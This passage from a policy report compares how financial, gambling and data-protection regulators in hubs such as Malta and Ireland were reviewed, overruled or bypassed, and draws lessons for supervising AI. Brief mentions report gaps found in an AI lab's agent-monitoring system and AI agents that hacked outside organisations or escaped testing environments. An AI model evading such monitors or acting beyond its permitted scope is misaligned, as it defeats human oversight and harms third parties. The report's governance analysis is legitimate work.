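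The reviewers looked at how the MFSA had granted the licence and supervised the company since. They published their findings on 10 July without naming the company. Malta fully met expectations on staff and organisation, and largely met them on supervision and the use of its powers. It only partially met them on the authorisation, according to BusinessNow.mt, because the MFSA had granted the licence while "material issues" were still unresolved. ESMA told all national regulators to look more carefully at conflicts of interest, companies' dealings with other parts of their group, and companies' computer systems, according to CMS's *ESMA* (2025).

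MFSA (2025) welcomed the review the same day, saying it confirmed that Malta was "largely meeting expectations" overall and supported its position as a leading crypto jurisdiction. That is a fair average of the grades, but the low grade was for the decision to grant the licence, which gave the company access to the whole EU. Malta's regulator had plenty of competent staff and Curaçao's had far fewer, yet both approved first and settled the questions later, a problem that more money or staff wouldn't have fixed.

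OKX's case suggests that a company may still have unresolved compliance issues when it gets its licence. In April 2025, three months after the MFSA licensed OKX, the FIAU fined its Maltese company about $1.2 million for breaches dating back to 2023. It is unclear whether OKX was the company that ESMA reviewed. The MFSA's chief executive also chairs the FIAU's board, although the board doesn't see individual cases.

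ESMA took about three months from ordering the review to publishing it, while the FATF took 31 months from the visit to Malta to the grey-listing. ESMA's reviewers also examined the licensing decision more closely, because they could follow one application through the regulator's process. But ESMA had no penalty like the grey list. The licence stayed in force, and a consultant whom Cointelegraph interviewed didn't expect anyone to revoke or reassess it. Some governments concluded instead that the EU should supervise large crypto companies itself.

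### Certifying states

Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed a version of this for AI in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. A new international organisation would check whether each state had rules that met a minimum standard and was enforcing them on the companies in its territory. It would certify states, but wouldn't license companies or inspect their models. Participating states would refuse imports of products made with AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell those states the specialised chips that AI needs.

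Their models are the FATF and the United Nations agencies for aviation and shipping. The aviation agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization, audits whether a state's authority licenses pilots, inspects airlines and investigates accidents properly. The United States runs a similar programme, under which its aviation regulator found in May 2021 that Mexico's regulator didn't meet international standards. Mexican airlines then couldn't add routes to the United States until September 2023, even though the US regulator hadn't found fault with the airlines themselves.

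That seems unfair to a well-run airline, but an airline that loses business because its regulator is weak has a reason to lobby for a stronger one. In a licensing hub, certification would make light supervision costly for the licensees, and through them for the state.

The proposal suits a licensing hub better than the large AI powers. Countries could shut out AI products licensed in a small state without much harm to themselves, but few could do without American models, and the organisation would know this when judging the United States. Certification might therefore repeat the FATF's bias, but it would still restrain a hub that sold easy approvals, which is the danger here.

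An all-or-nothing certificate would also be hard to withdraw, for the same reason that Victoria found it hard to close Crown's casino. Many blameless companies would lose their markets at once. The FATF's system is easier to use because it has several steps, from follow-up reports to the grey list. An AI organisation could first restrict a state's certificate, for example by rejecting the state's new licences while still accepting existing ones.

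### What reviewers would need to open

No body yet reviews AI licensing authorities, so this paragraph is inference from the financial reviews. The FATF can rate countries because they have all accepted the same 40 rules. AI has no comparable set of rules, and reviewers from different countries would disagree about how safe a hiring system or a chatbot needs to be. But they could agree on whether a regulator had resolved the questions it raised itself. The leaked Curaçao files and ESMA's criticism of Malta both concerned issues that officials or reviewers considered important and that were still unresolved at approval. Reviewers could count such issues in an AI licence file without agreeing on how safe the system needs to be.

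The reviewers would have to choose the files themselves. Suppose a hub has 600 licensees and 10% of their files contain a serious unanswered question. If the reviewers pick 30 files at random, the chance that they find at least one such file is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. If only 5% of the files contain such a question, the chance falls to about 79%, and they would need to open around 60 files to raise it to 95%. A random sample could still miss the licensee the state most depends on, so they should add the files of the five licensees that pay the state the most. If the hub licenses only a handful of AI developers, they can read every file.

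Refused and withdrawn applications matter as much as successful ones, because a hub that is strict only with small applicants can still have a refusal rate that looks reasonable. To detect this, reviewers need to check whether the regulator licensed a large company with the same fault as a small one it refused. Withdrawn applications should be included because companies that expect a refusal often withdraw first.

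A stronger test would follow the study of American bank examiners, which compared two supervisors' judgements of the same bank. Reviewers could remove the names and final decisions from a set of licensing files and ask assessors in another country whether they would have granted the licences. If the hub's own staff were consistently more generous, and most generous to the companies that pay it the most, that would be better evidence of capture than any statement about its culture. The method would work well for hiring tools and customer-service systems, but badly for the most capable models, because any expert could guess the developer.

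Test results are the hardest item. A summary of which tests a system passed is nearly useless, so reviewers would also need the tests it failed, the evaluators' notes and a chance to rerun some tests on the version in use. The evaluation group METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) that two outside researchers with deep access needed only three weeks to find gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents. Companies will object that reviewers might leak their secrets, and Curaçao's portal shows that the fear has some basis. Reviewers could read the files and run the tests on the regulator's premises and take away only their conclusions. The law would have to make accepting this a condition of the licence, because a hub could otherwise claim that confidentiality obliged it to refuse.

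### Who would review, and how often

Reviewers have interests too. An official from a rival hub might be harsh to win business, or lenient in the hope of similar treatment later. An official from the licensee's own country might want to protect the licensee. The best reviewers for an AI hub would come from countries where many people use the licensed systems but few companies build them, and they would borrow technical staff from elsewhere.

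Even a good review body finds it hard to stay independent of its members. The FIAU's director, Alfred Zammit, is vice-chair of Moneyval from 2026 to 2028, according to Malta Business Weekly's *FIAU imposed €1.34 million in penalties*. Malta's next evaluation is due at about the end of that term. Zammit's experience makes him an obvious candidate, and he won't be assessing his own agency, but the colleagues who debate Malta's ratings will know him well. An AI body could bar officials from holding office in it while their own country is under review.

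Malta and the Isle of Man are getting a full evaluation every ten years, which would be far too slow for AI because a system licensed just after one visit might be replaced several times before the next. A small team could instead examine a sample of files every year, much as ESMA examined a single file, and carry out a full review every three years or whenever the sample looked bad. The reviewers should publish both their first findings and their reassessments, so that outsiders can see why a state regained its good standing.

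An international network of AI safety institutes might do some of this work. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore, Kenya and the EU, set it up in November 2024 and later renamed it to emphasise measurement and evaluation. The institutes have tested AI models together and compared their methods. They aren't known to review each other, and most have no power to license or refuse anything, so there would be few regulatory decisions to review. Their joint tests could still help a future peer review, because they show how far results differ when separate teams test the same model.

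The EU is closer to having the legal basis for such reviews. Its general law on product safety checks, which also applies to AI systems under the AI Act, provides for peer reviews of national authorities. But these cover only authorities "wishing to participate", and an authority that was lenient with its country's most important companies would be unlikely to volunteer.

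## Supervision by an authority above the state

The EU's markets authority, ESMA, could criticise Malta for licensing a crypto company too early, but it couldn't revoke the licence. An authority above the state could have that power. It might supervise companies itself, as the European Central Bank does with large banks. Or it might leave supervision to national regulators and overrule them when they are too lenient, as Europe's data protection authorities have done with Ireland's. A larger state can also attach conditions to aid, which is how the Netherlands got Curaçao to reform its gambling law.

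### The European Central Bank's joint teams

Until 2014 each euro country supervised its own banks. That November the European Central Bank (ECB) took over supervision of about 130 of the largest, which held about 85% of the euro area's banking assets. The ECB directly supervises a bank if its assets exceed €30 billion or equal at least 20% of its home country's GDP. The GDP test brings in banks that are small by European standards but very important to a small state.

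A joint team supervises each of these banks. Its coordinator can't be a national of the country where the bank has its headquarters. The coordinator leads a deputy from the home country's regulator, deputies from other euro countries where the bank has a large business, and staff from the ECB and the national regulators. The ECB's supervisory board, on which every national regulator has a seat, decides on capital requirements and sanctions.

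In *Supranational supervision* (2022), Rainer Haselmann, Shikhar Singla and Vikrant Vig tested whether the change made supervision stricter. They looked at risk weights, which determine how much capital a bank must hold against a loan. For example, if a bank must hold capital worth 10.5% of its risk-weighted loans, lending €100 million requires €5.25 million of capital at a risk weight of 50% and about €6 million at 57%. Large banks calculate these weights with their own models, so they save money if the supervisor accepts a model that produces low weights.

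The researchers studied 43 German banks, of which 29 moved to ECB supervision and 14 stayed with the German authorities. They compared loans to the same company from banks in both groups, so changes in the company's finances couldn't explain the result. After the move, the banks under the ECB raised their risk weights by about 7 percentage points relative to the others. Losses on the loans did not change, which suggests that supervision had become stricter rather than the loans riskier.

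Before the move to ECB supervision, the larger banks had reported risk weights 8.2 points lower than the smaller banks for the same borrowers, even though the larger banks lost more on those loans. That advantage disappeared under the ECB. The German authorities had not favoured banks with heavy losses in the same way, so sympathy for banks in trouble doesn't seem to explain the larger banks' advantage. Supervision was also stricter where a larger share of the supervisory team came from abroad. Across the euro area, large banks with mostly foreign teams raised their average risk weights by about 3.2 points compared with smaller banks whose teams were more local.

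Stricter supervision had drawbacks. The ECB's banks cut their lending to the same company by about 10% more than the other banks did, and companies that relied on the ECB's banks had lower sales and employment. Riskier loans moved to the smaller banks that the German authorities still supervised. The ECB also seemed to know less about its banks, whose models became worse at distinguishing good borrowers from bad among the safer loans.

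Germany doesn't depend on its banks as a licensing hub depends on its licensees, and the banks that moved were much larger than those that stayed. But favouring large banks is what one would expect of a regulator under pressure from important companies, and it ended when people from outside Germany took charge.

### When the centre decides and the locals inspect

A central authority still needs local inspectors, and they may not share its aims. In *Supervisory Incentives in a Banking Union*, Carletti, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez (2017) modelled a national supervisor that decides how hard to inspect banks and must report what it finds to a stricter central authority, which decides how to respond. In the model, if the central authority closes banks that the national supervisor would have spared, the national supervisor has less reason to look for problems.

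But there is also an effect in the other direction. Stricter rules are more expensive to follow, so more banks break them, and the national supervisor then has more to gain from catching them. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the two effects combine. Let e be the chance that an inspection uncovers a bank's true position, n the share of banks breaking the rules, and v the value to the national supervisor of catching one. If inspecting costs ke²/2, the supervisor does best by choosing

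e = n × v / k

With k at 10, n at 20% and v at 20, the chance is 40%. If a slightly stricter centre takes over, and n rises to 30% while v falls to 18, the chance rises to 54%. If the centre is so strict that v falls to 5, the chance drops to 20%, even if n rises to 40%.

The version published in 2021, *Supervisory Incentives in a Banking Union*, also concludes that central control makes inspections more thorough if the two supervisors want similar things, but makes them less thorough and banks riskier if they want very different things. A licensing hub is probably closer to the second case, because its regulator may see a closure as lost jobs and income while the central authority sees mainly the harm prevented. The central authority would therefore need its own inspectors in the hub. Carletti and colleagues also note that the ECB can take over supervision of any smaller bank, which gives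 national supervisors a reason to be diligent.

### Pilatus Bank

Malta's financial regulator licensed Pilatus Bank in 2014. In March 2016, the regulator and the FIAU, Malta's anti-money-laundering agency, inspected the bank for a week, according to the European Commission's letter about the case, *Request to investigate a possible breach of Union law* (Astola, 2017). The Malta Independent (2018) reported that the FIAU found serious breaches of anti-money-laundering rules, made a follow-up visit and then said the issues were closed.

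The journalist Daphne Caruana Galizia had published allegations that politically connected people used Pilatus Bank to receive kickbacks, which they denied. A car bomb killed her on 16 October 2017. A week later the Commission asked the European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates the EU's national bank supervisors, to investigate Malta's handling of the bank.

Malta froze Pilatus Bank's business only in March 2018, after American prosecutors had charged its chairman, Ali Sadr Hasheminejad, with helping to evade sanctions on Iran, according to IFC Review's *EU starts formal probe of Malta anti-money laundering agency over Pilatus bank* (2024). A jury convicted him in 2020, but a judge dismissed the case that year after prosecutors admitted failing to disclose evidence. The Maltese supervisors' own inspectors had reported problems at the bank two years before the indictment, so the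 dismissal doesn't clear the supervisors.

The EBA examined the two Maltese authorities separately. EBA (2018) concluded that the FIAU had broken EU law in supervising Pilatus and recommended how to put this right. The FIAU said it had "serious reservations" about how the EBA conducted the inquiry, according to MaltaToday's *FIAU breached anti-money laundering rules over Pilatus Bank, EBA says*. MaltaToday's *No breach of EU law by MFSA on Pilatus supervision, EBA says* reported that the EBA found no breach by the financial regulator but recommended improvements there too.

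The EBA made its recommendation in July 2018, almost nine months after the Commission's request. The Commission then issued a formal opinion in November that Malta had to do more, according to FinTech Futures' *EC gets cross with Malta over AML supervision*.

The EBA could question Maltese officials and tell the FIAU what to change, but it couldn't inspect, fine or close Pilatus Bank. If a national authority ignored both a recommendation and a formal opinion, the EBA could sometimes give orders directly to a bank, but only under EU rules that applied to banks directly. The money-laundering rules didn't qualify because they were then in a directive, which each country had to turn into its own law. Only the ECB can withdraw a bank's licence in the euro area, and it withdrew Pilatus's in November 2018. But Pilatus was too small to be supervised by one of the ECB's joint teams, and preventing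 money laundering wasn't the ECB's job.

### The Anti-Money Laundering Authority

Pilatus was one of several scandals that led the EU to create an Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA), based in Frankfurt. AMLA took over the EBA's anti-money-laundering powers at the end of 2025, according to Arendt's *Regulation creating EU-wide AML/CFT authority known as AMLA*. From January 2028 it will directly supervise 40 companies or groups, according to Jones Day's *Direct Supervisory Powers of the New European Anti-Money Laundering Authority* (2025). AMLA will choose them in 2027, using data that national supervisors had until August 2026 to collect, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *AMLA issues reporting package for the identification of provisionally eligible obliged entities* (2026).

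AMLA will directly supervise selected high-risk financial companies that operate in at least six member states, and at least one company from every member state. A small bank like Pilatus would probably not be among them. But if a national supervisor fails to deal with serious breaches at a company AMLA hasn't selected, AMLA can ask the Commission for permission to take over supervision, which the EBA could not do in 2018.

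The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) can't directly supervise an online casino. *Regulation (EU) 2024/1620* (2024), which created AMLA, limits its direct supervision to the financial sector, including crypto companies. Gambling companies must also follow the anti-money-laundering rules, but the law puts them in the non-financial sector, where AMLA only coordinates and oversees national supervisors. It can review how Malta's Financial Intelligence Analysis Unit (FIAU) supervises Maltese casinos and recommend changes, but the FIAU still inspects and fines them.

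A hub's gambling licensees therefore remain under the supervisor whose independence is in doubt, while its banks and crypto companies may come under AMLA. AMLA's work, like the FATF's reviews, does not cover addiction or unpaid winnings.

### The dispute over crypto companies

The European Commission proposed a larger change for crypto in December 2025. It wanted ESMA to supervise every crypto company in the EU, according to a paper by the Council of the EU (2026), which represents national governments. France, Italy and Austria had already called for central supervision of the large ones.

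Malta objected to centralising crypto supervision at EU level more openly than governments usually do in such disputes. It would have had to give up direct oversight of well-known companies such as Crypto.com and Gemini, according to Bloomberg Government's *‘Blockchain Island’ Faces Off Against EU Over Crypto Regulation* (2026). BusinessNow.mt's *Too early to centralise crypto supervision at EU level* reported that Malta's financial regulator argued it was too soon to judge EU crypto rules that had been in force for only nine months. The regulator also said that another layer of supervision could hold the industry back.

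D'Amore (2026), who runs the Maltese business of the crypto company Blockchain.com, argues more bluntly in *ESMA's push for direct control on crypto* that the plan is an attempt by larger countries to win market share. D'Amore has an interest in the outcome, but the complaint isn't absurd, because ESMA is based in Paris and companies may prefer to put their staff near their supervisors.

By May 2026 most governments wanted ESMA to supervise only "significant" crypto companies, according to Council of the EU (2026). In October they agreed a common position on the whole package, which would also have ESMA supervise the most important cross-border trading venues, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets financial overhaul to unify markets and reshape savings into investment* (2026). PwC Legal reported that the European Parliament's draft position also softened the Commission's plan for crypto.

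The ECB backed the transfer on 18 November and said ESMA should have the power to authorise, supervise and punish crypto companies. Governments and the Parliament were still negotiating then, according to CryptoDesk's *La BCE veut placer les grandes plateformes crypto sous la supervision* (2026). In early December, Malta was still supervising the companies it had licensed.

If ESMA supervises only the significant crypto companies, risky business could move to companies small enough to stay with a lenient national regulator. In Germany, risky lending moved in the same way to banks below the ECB's threshold. ESMA would also need the power to take over supervision of a small company.

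### Overruling Ireland's data protection regulator

EU data protection law, the GDPR, leaves supervision with national regulators but lets them overrule one another. A company that operates across the EU deals mainly with the regulator of the country where it has its European headquarters. For Meta, Google, Apple, Microsoft, TikTok and LinkedIn, that country is Ireland, which collects a large part of its corporation tax from such companies.

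Before Ireland's Data Protection Commission decides a cross-border case, it sends a draft decision to the other regulators concerned, which have four weeks to object. If they can't agree, the European Data Protection Board, made up of the national regulators, settles the dispute by vote. The commission must then follow the board's ruling in its final decision.

The board's published rulings show what Ireland first proposed, which makes them unusually good evidence about a national regulator's leniency.

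| Case and year | Fine in Ireland's draft | Final fine |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, late report of a data breach (2020) | €135,000–275,000 | €450,000 |
| WhatsApp, information given to users (2021) | €30–50 million | €225 million |
| Instagram, children's data (2022) | €202–405 million | €405 million |
| Facebook, advertising (2023) | €28–36 million | €210 million |
| Instagram, advertising (2023) | €18–23 million | €180 million |
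| Meta, transfers of data to the US (2023) | None | €1.2 billion |

These fines totalled €2.2 billion, while the highest figures in Ireland's drafts added up to about €514 million. The Instagram case about children is the exception, because Ireland had already proposed a heavy fine.

The board could overrule Ireland's draft decisions, but it couldn't make Ireland produce them faster. On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect, campaigners complained about Facebook's and Instagram's advertising, and the final decisions came in January 2023. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties said that Ireland had left 98% of the 164 major cases referred to it unresolved. In an emergency the board can act sooner, as it did in October 2023 when Norway asked it to extend a ban on some of Meta's personalised advertising to the whole area the GDPR covers.

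Ireland's regulator rejected the charge that it was protecting the companies. It said critics had counted only some of its work. By its own figures, it had taken the lead on 969 cross-border complaints by the end of 2021 and concluded 65% of them, many by getting the company to settle with the person who complained. It also argued that Irish courts would overturn its decisions if it rushed them or denied companies a fair hearing.

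The Irish Data Protection Commission's record of fines is now its strongest defence. By January 2026 it had imposed about €4 billion, more than half of all fines under the GDPR, according to the law firm DLA Piper. In 2024 and 2025 it fined LinkedIn €310 million, TikTok €530 million and Meta €342 million in two cases, and the European Data Protection Board did not have to settle a dispute in any of them. But the commission had collected only a small fraction of the total, because companies can delay payment by appealing.

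At least €1.7 billion of the totals came from increases after the board stepped in, so the totals don't show that Ireland was always strict. But the later cases suggest that Ireland learned what its peers would accept, in which case the board's power to overrule had an effect even when nobody used it.

When the board told Ireland's regulator to open a new investigation into Meta's use of data, the regulator sued, arguing that the order interfered with its independence. It lost in the EU's General Court in January 2025. A new EU law will address the delays from April 2027 by giving the lead regulator 15 months to produce a draft decision in most cross-border cases, and up to a year more in complicated ones.

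### Dutch loans to Curaçao

Curaçao belongs to the Kingdom of the Netherlands but makes its own gambling law, so the Dutch government couldn't order a reform. It gained a different kind of power in 2020, when the pandemic stopped tourism and Curaçao needed loans to keep its government running.

That November Curaçao accepted reforms, including a new gambling law and a public regulator, in return for further support. The Netherlands eventually lent the island more than 900 million guilders (roughly €450 million). The loans equalled about 15 years of fees from all 617 gambling licences, and no licensee could make a comparable offer to keep the old system.

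The loans got Curaçao to pass the law, but parliament did not approve it until December 2024, more than four years after the agreement. Many politicians on the island resented Dutch control, and the Netherlands gave up its original plan for a powerful body to oversee reforms across its Caribbean countries. By then it had paid out most of the loans, though Curaçao still owed the money and needed Dutch help to refinance the debt in 2023.

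Ending sub-licensing after almost three decades was an achievement, but the new regulator still approved companies whose owners it had not properly identified. The agreement gave the Dutch no regular way to inspect licence files and see how the regulator was applying the law.

A lender could instead release the money in instalments, each only after outside reviewers had examined a random sample of files. This would work only while the state needed the money, and it would give an unelected lender a lot of influence over the government. The Netherlands also had its own interests, because it opened a licensed online gambling market in 2021 and the companies it taxes compete with companies licensed in Curaçao.

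### What the EU's AI Office controls

In the EU, an authority above the state already supervises some AI. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and serve as a base for other companies' products. National authorities cannot enforce those rules.

The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the office can evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It doesn't issue licences, so a developer can release a model without its permission. Its powers are therefore closer to revoking a licence than to granting one.

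The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

The first major test of the EU's AI Act is an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment, according to *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026). The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so even a central authority with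 strong powers may lack jurisdiction over harm that occurs during testing.

The original AI Act let the AI Office supervise an AI system if the same company had developed both the system and its underlying model. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the Act to make that power exclusive and to cover systems and models developed by different companies in the same group. The AI Office also takes over supervision of AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines.

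| AI system | Main supervisor |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose model | AI Office |
| A hiring tool that the model's developer builds on it | AI Office |
| A chatbot built into a very large online platform | AI Office |
| A hiring tool that an unrelated company builds on the same model | National authorities |
| AI in a medical device or used to run a power grid | National authorities |
| AI that a police force develops for its own use | National authorities |

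Two hiring tools that use the same model and do the same job could therefore have different supervisors. National authorities also supervise most companies that use AI systems without developing them.

AI Office staff may enter the EU business premises of companies the Office supervises, copy records and seal rooms, and national authorities must help if a company obstructs them, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until a company complies. When it finds a breach, it must publish the decision, including the company's name and any penalty.

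The amendments also reduce the risk that companies will shop for a lenient assessor. The Commission is now responsible for any outside assessment that a system under the AI Office's control needs before sale. It appoints an approved assessor to act on its behalf and can remove one that does the work badly. The company still pays the assessor directly but no longer chooses it. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the change as stronger central enforcement, although most of the rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet.

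Applying the evidence from gambling hubs to this division is an inference. The AI Office supervises the few developers that a small state would find hardest to refuse, so the EU has centralised supervision where concentration is most dangerous. The rest of the AI industry is closer to Malta's gambling industry, with many moderately sized companies selling across borders. If a member state came to depend on makers of hiring or education software, its own authority would still supervise them. Authorities in other member states could act against a product sold on their markets, but the AI Office has no general power to take over supervision from a lenient authority, whereas the ECB can take over supervision of a small bank.

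*Supranational supervision*, by Thorsten Beck and Wolf Wagner, presents a model in which central supervision is most useful when failures harm people in many countries and those countries are otherwise similar. AI hiring tools seem to meet the first condition. The second is less certain, because countries disagree about how far employers may rely on software, and a central authority would have to impose one answer.

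### Whether the higher body can be captured too

An authority above the state can be captured by the companies it supervises. The Office of Thrift Supervision, an American federal regulator, deferred to Washington Mutual before the bank collapsed. Moving decisions to a higher authority also gives companies a single place to lobby, and a mistake by that authority affects every country under it at once. *The architecture of supervision* (2019), an ECB working paper, adds that a central supervisor may lack specialised local knowledge.

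The case for supervision above the state is that a larger authority usually depends less on any one industry. Malta's gambling companies produce 6.3% of its GDP but only about 0.008% of the EU's. An EU authority could close the largest of them without much effect on its budget. It would also consider the harm to Austrian and German players, which a self-interested Maltese government could ignore. However, it would have little more reason than Malta to protect players in Brazil or Iran.

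That argument is much weaker for the most capable AI models. Europe's companies and public services use models from a few American developers, so withdrawing one of these models could disrupt the whole EU. Those developers also have the support of a powerful government. In September 2025 the Commission delayed a €2.95 billion competition fine on Google while officials worried about trade talks with the United States, but imposed it a few days later. An EU regulator can therefore resist this pressure, though it is not immune to it.

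National interests can also influence a higher body through the way it makes decisions. In April 2019, EBA staff proposed a finding that Danish and Estonian supervisors had broken EU law over Danske Bank, whose Estonian branch had handled about €200 billion of suspicious payments. The EBA's board, made up of national supervisors, voted the proposal down. These supervisors had no obvious financial interest in Danske, but each could expect to face a similar inquiry one day.

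AMLA's founders tried to avoid this. A small board of full-time members, who must act in the EU's interest, will make decisions about the companies AMLA supervises directly, while national supervisors sit mainly on a separate board. The data protection board consists of national regulators, yet it has been strict with Ireland. That may be because a lenient Irish decision affects people in the other members' countries, whereas a finding against Denmark would mainly have embarrassed a colleague.

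The higher body also needs a clear purpose. The European Parliament's draft on financial supervision would give ESMA a competitiveness mandate, according to PwC Legal. ESMA might then have to weigh investor protection against the industry's growth, much as the Malta Gaming Authority does with gambling. The AI Office has a similar conflict because it both enforces the AI Act and helps promote European AI, and it belongs to a Commission that also negotiates trade deals.

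The EU's AI Office has less financial reason to be lenient. It collects no licence fees, and the fines it imposes on companies over the AI systems it supervises go into the EU's general budget. It can recover its enforcement costs from a company only when it finds a breach. But it depends on the Commission and the EU's budget process for its staff, and the amending law provides only for "adequate resources".

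If the AI Office does become too lenient, its exclusive control could also make that leniency harder to expose. American state and federal examiners take turns examining the same bank, so one can expose the other's leniency. A national authority that suspects a problem with a system under the AI Office's control can only ask the office to investigate, and the office has four months to agree or explain why it won't. The law doesn't require the office to publish that explanation, so people in the country that asked may never learn why it refused.

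## What the customers' countries can do

A country whose residents use a foreign licensee's services can act without waiting for the licensing hub or an authority above it. In rough order of force, it can recognise the hub's licence, require one of its own, tax what its residents spend, block websites and payments, or let its residents sue. Most countries combine several of these.

If the customers' country accepts a hub's licence, companies face no extra costs, but the country relies on a regulator it doesn't control. If it requires its own licence, it sets the rules and can revoke permission, though only companies that want to operate legally will apply. Taxing residents' gambling, wherever the company is based, removes one reason for companies to move to a low-tax hub. It also gives the customers' country a financial stake in gambling, so its motives may be mixed too.

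Customers' countries can block companies that ignore their rules by having internet providers block a casino's website or banks stop payments to it. In October 2006 the United States banned payments to illegal gambling sites, and PartyGaming, a Gibraltar company, left the American market after losing more than half its stock market value in a day. PokerStars and Full Tilt stayed, and in 2011 prosecutors alleged that they had got payments past the banks by disguising them as purchases of goods such as golf balls and jewellery. Website blocks are cheap to evade, since a Curaçao licensee can apply to add another web domain for €250.

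Players can sue to recover their losses years later without a regulator's help, but a judgment is worth little unless the company has assets the court can reach.

Trade law limits what the customers' countries may do, at least on paper. Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean gambling hub, challenged American restrictions on online gambling at the World Trade Organization and won part of its case in 2005. Arbitrators later let it retaliate by suspending American intellectual property rights worth $21 million a year, far less than the $3.4 billion it had asked for. Antigua isn't known to have used this right, and the two countries never settled the dispute, so Antigua didn't get its American market back.

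### Britain drops its list of trusted licences

Britain has tried both recognising foreign licences and requiring its own. Under a law that took effect in September 2007, companies from Gibraltar and the European Economic Area could advertise online gambling in Britain under their home licences. So could companies from places on an approved list, which included Alderney, the Isle of Man, Tasmania and, later, Antigua. Companies based abroad needed no British licence and paid no British gambling duty.

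William Hill and Ladbrokes moved much of their online business to Gibraltar in 2009. A company in Britain owed £15 million in duty on £100 million of gross profit from British customers. A company that chose Gibraltar's regulator instead paid at most £425,000 a year in gambling tax.

The Gambling (Licensing and Advertising) Act 2014 ended this arrangement. From 1 November 2014, any company offering online gambling to customers in Britain needed a British licence. From 1 December, it also owed a 15% tax on its gross profit from those customers, wherever it was based. Gibraltar's industry association challenged both changes. The High Court rejected its case against the licence, and in 2017 the EU's Court of Justice rejected its main argument against the tax. The Court of Justice treated Britain and Gibraltar as a single member state for this purpose, so the EU's freedom to provide services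 didn't apply between them.

The hubs lost their easy access to Britain but kept most of the industry. Gibraltar had roughly 3,000 gambling jobs at the time and now has about 3,500. Online gambling was still about a fifth of the Isle of Man's economy in 2017-18. The companies had offices, trained staff and low corporate taxes there, and many had customers in other countries. The hubs might have grown faster without the change, but a hub that predicts ruin when a customers' country requires its own licence is probably exaggerating.

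The British regulator could now punish the hubs' companies itself. In August 2017 it imposed a £7.8 million penalty package on 888, a Gibraltar company, mainly because more than 7,000 people who had barred themselves from gambling could still use their accounts. The British government also sets the tax, and Gibraltar had no vote when the rate on online casino games rose to 21% in 2019 and to 40% in April 2026.

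Britain also gave up the power to threaten a whole hub with removal from its list, a threat that may have made Alderney stricter with Full Tilt. Now it has to check each company. TGP Europe, an Isle of Man company, used its British licence to run websites for Asian betting brands that sponsored English football clubs. In May 2025 it gave up the licence after the regulator fined it £3.3 million and demanded improvements, including better checks on its business partners.

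### How players win refunds from Maltese casinos

Customers' countries in the EU faced a further difficulty because Maltese companies claimed a right under EU law to serve residents of other member states. Austria reserved online casino games for a single licence holder, and Germany banned most of them until July 2021. Maltese licensees offered the games in both countries anyway, with advertising and websites in German.

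Nicholas Emiliou is an advocate general, an independent adviser who proposes rulings to the EU's Court of Justice. His *Opinion of Advocate General Emiliou* (2026) describes how players who had lost money then sued at home, as EU law allows consumers to do. They argued that contracts for illegal services are void, so the companies had to return their stakes. The companies replied that the national bans broke EU law. Most courts sided with the players, and thousands of claims followed. Litigation funders pay for many of them in return for a share of the refund.

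An Austrian court can't directly seize a company's money in Malta. But under an EU regulation called Brussels I bis, a judgment from one member state takes effect in the others without a new trial. Courts in those states can refuse it only on a few grounds, such as that recognition would be "manifestly contrary to public policy", and they can't review whether the foreign judge decided the case correctly. Players therefore expected to collect their refunds in Malta.

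### Article 56A

Malta added Article 56A to its Gaming Act in 2023. The amendment was tabled as Bill 55 on 24 April and was in force by the end of June, according to the *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-683/24* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026). The article bars lawsuits against licensees, their staff and their senior officers if the claim undermines the legality of gambling services under a Maltese licence and concerns an activity that is lawful in Malta. Maltese courts must also refuse to recognise or enforce foreign judgments in such cases.

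The article closely fits refund claims, which succeed only if the service was illegal where the player lived. It doesn't seem to protect a casino from claims such as those for unpaid winnings, which rely on the contract being valid and so don't undermine the licence.

By 1 August 2023, a Maltese court had used it for the first time, to reject an Austrian judgment. MaltaToday's *Commission launches infringement proceedings over Malta's legal shielding of gaming companies* dates another ruling to the same year. In that case, Judge Toni Abela refused to enforce an order to seize money owed to the gambling company TSG Interactive Gaming Europe, holding that Malta's constitution took precedence over EU law.

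Judge Mark Simiana gave a more careful justification on 30 January 2026, when he refused to enforce a Viennese judgment against Virtual Digital Services. *Maltese Court refuses recognition of Austrian gambling judgment* (Mizzi, 2026), written by the company's lawyer, sets out the judge's reasoning. Simiana accepted that he couldn't re-examine whether Austrian gambling law complied with EU law, and looked only at what recognition would do in Malta. He held that it would make a Maltese licence ineffective for serving Austrians, and that the freedom to provide services across the EU was a fundamental part of Malta's legal order. He saw no conflict between Brussels I bis and Article 56A because the regulation has a public policy exception.

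Maltese judges have not always protected licensees. They have declined to apply Article 56A in cases under other EU rules that contain no public policy exception, and appeals against some of those decisions were pending in January.

### Malta's argument and the reply

The first of Malta's two legal defences is the freedom to provide services, which its licensees have relied on from the start. The EU court had found fault with Germany's old monopoly on sports betting, so a Maltese company had some reason to doubt that the bans it ignored were valid.

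The second part is public policy. In the *MGA Statement following Letter of Formal Notice on Article 56A*, the Malta Gaming Authority (MGA) argues that the article only writes down a long-standing Maltese policy, under an exception already in the EU regulation, and creates no new ground for refusing judgments. The MGA also denies that the article is a blanket ban and says its own rules protect players wherever they live.

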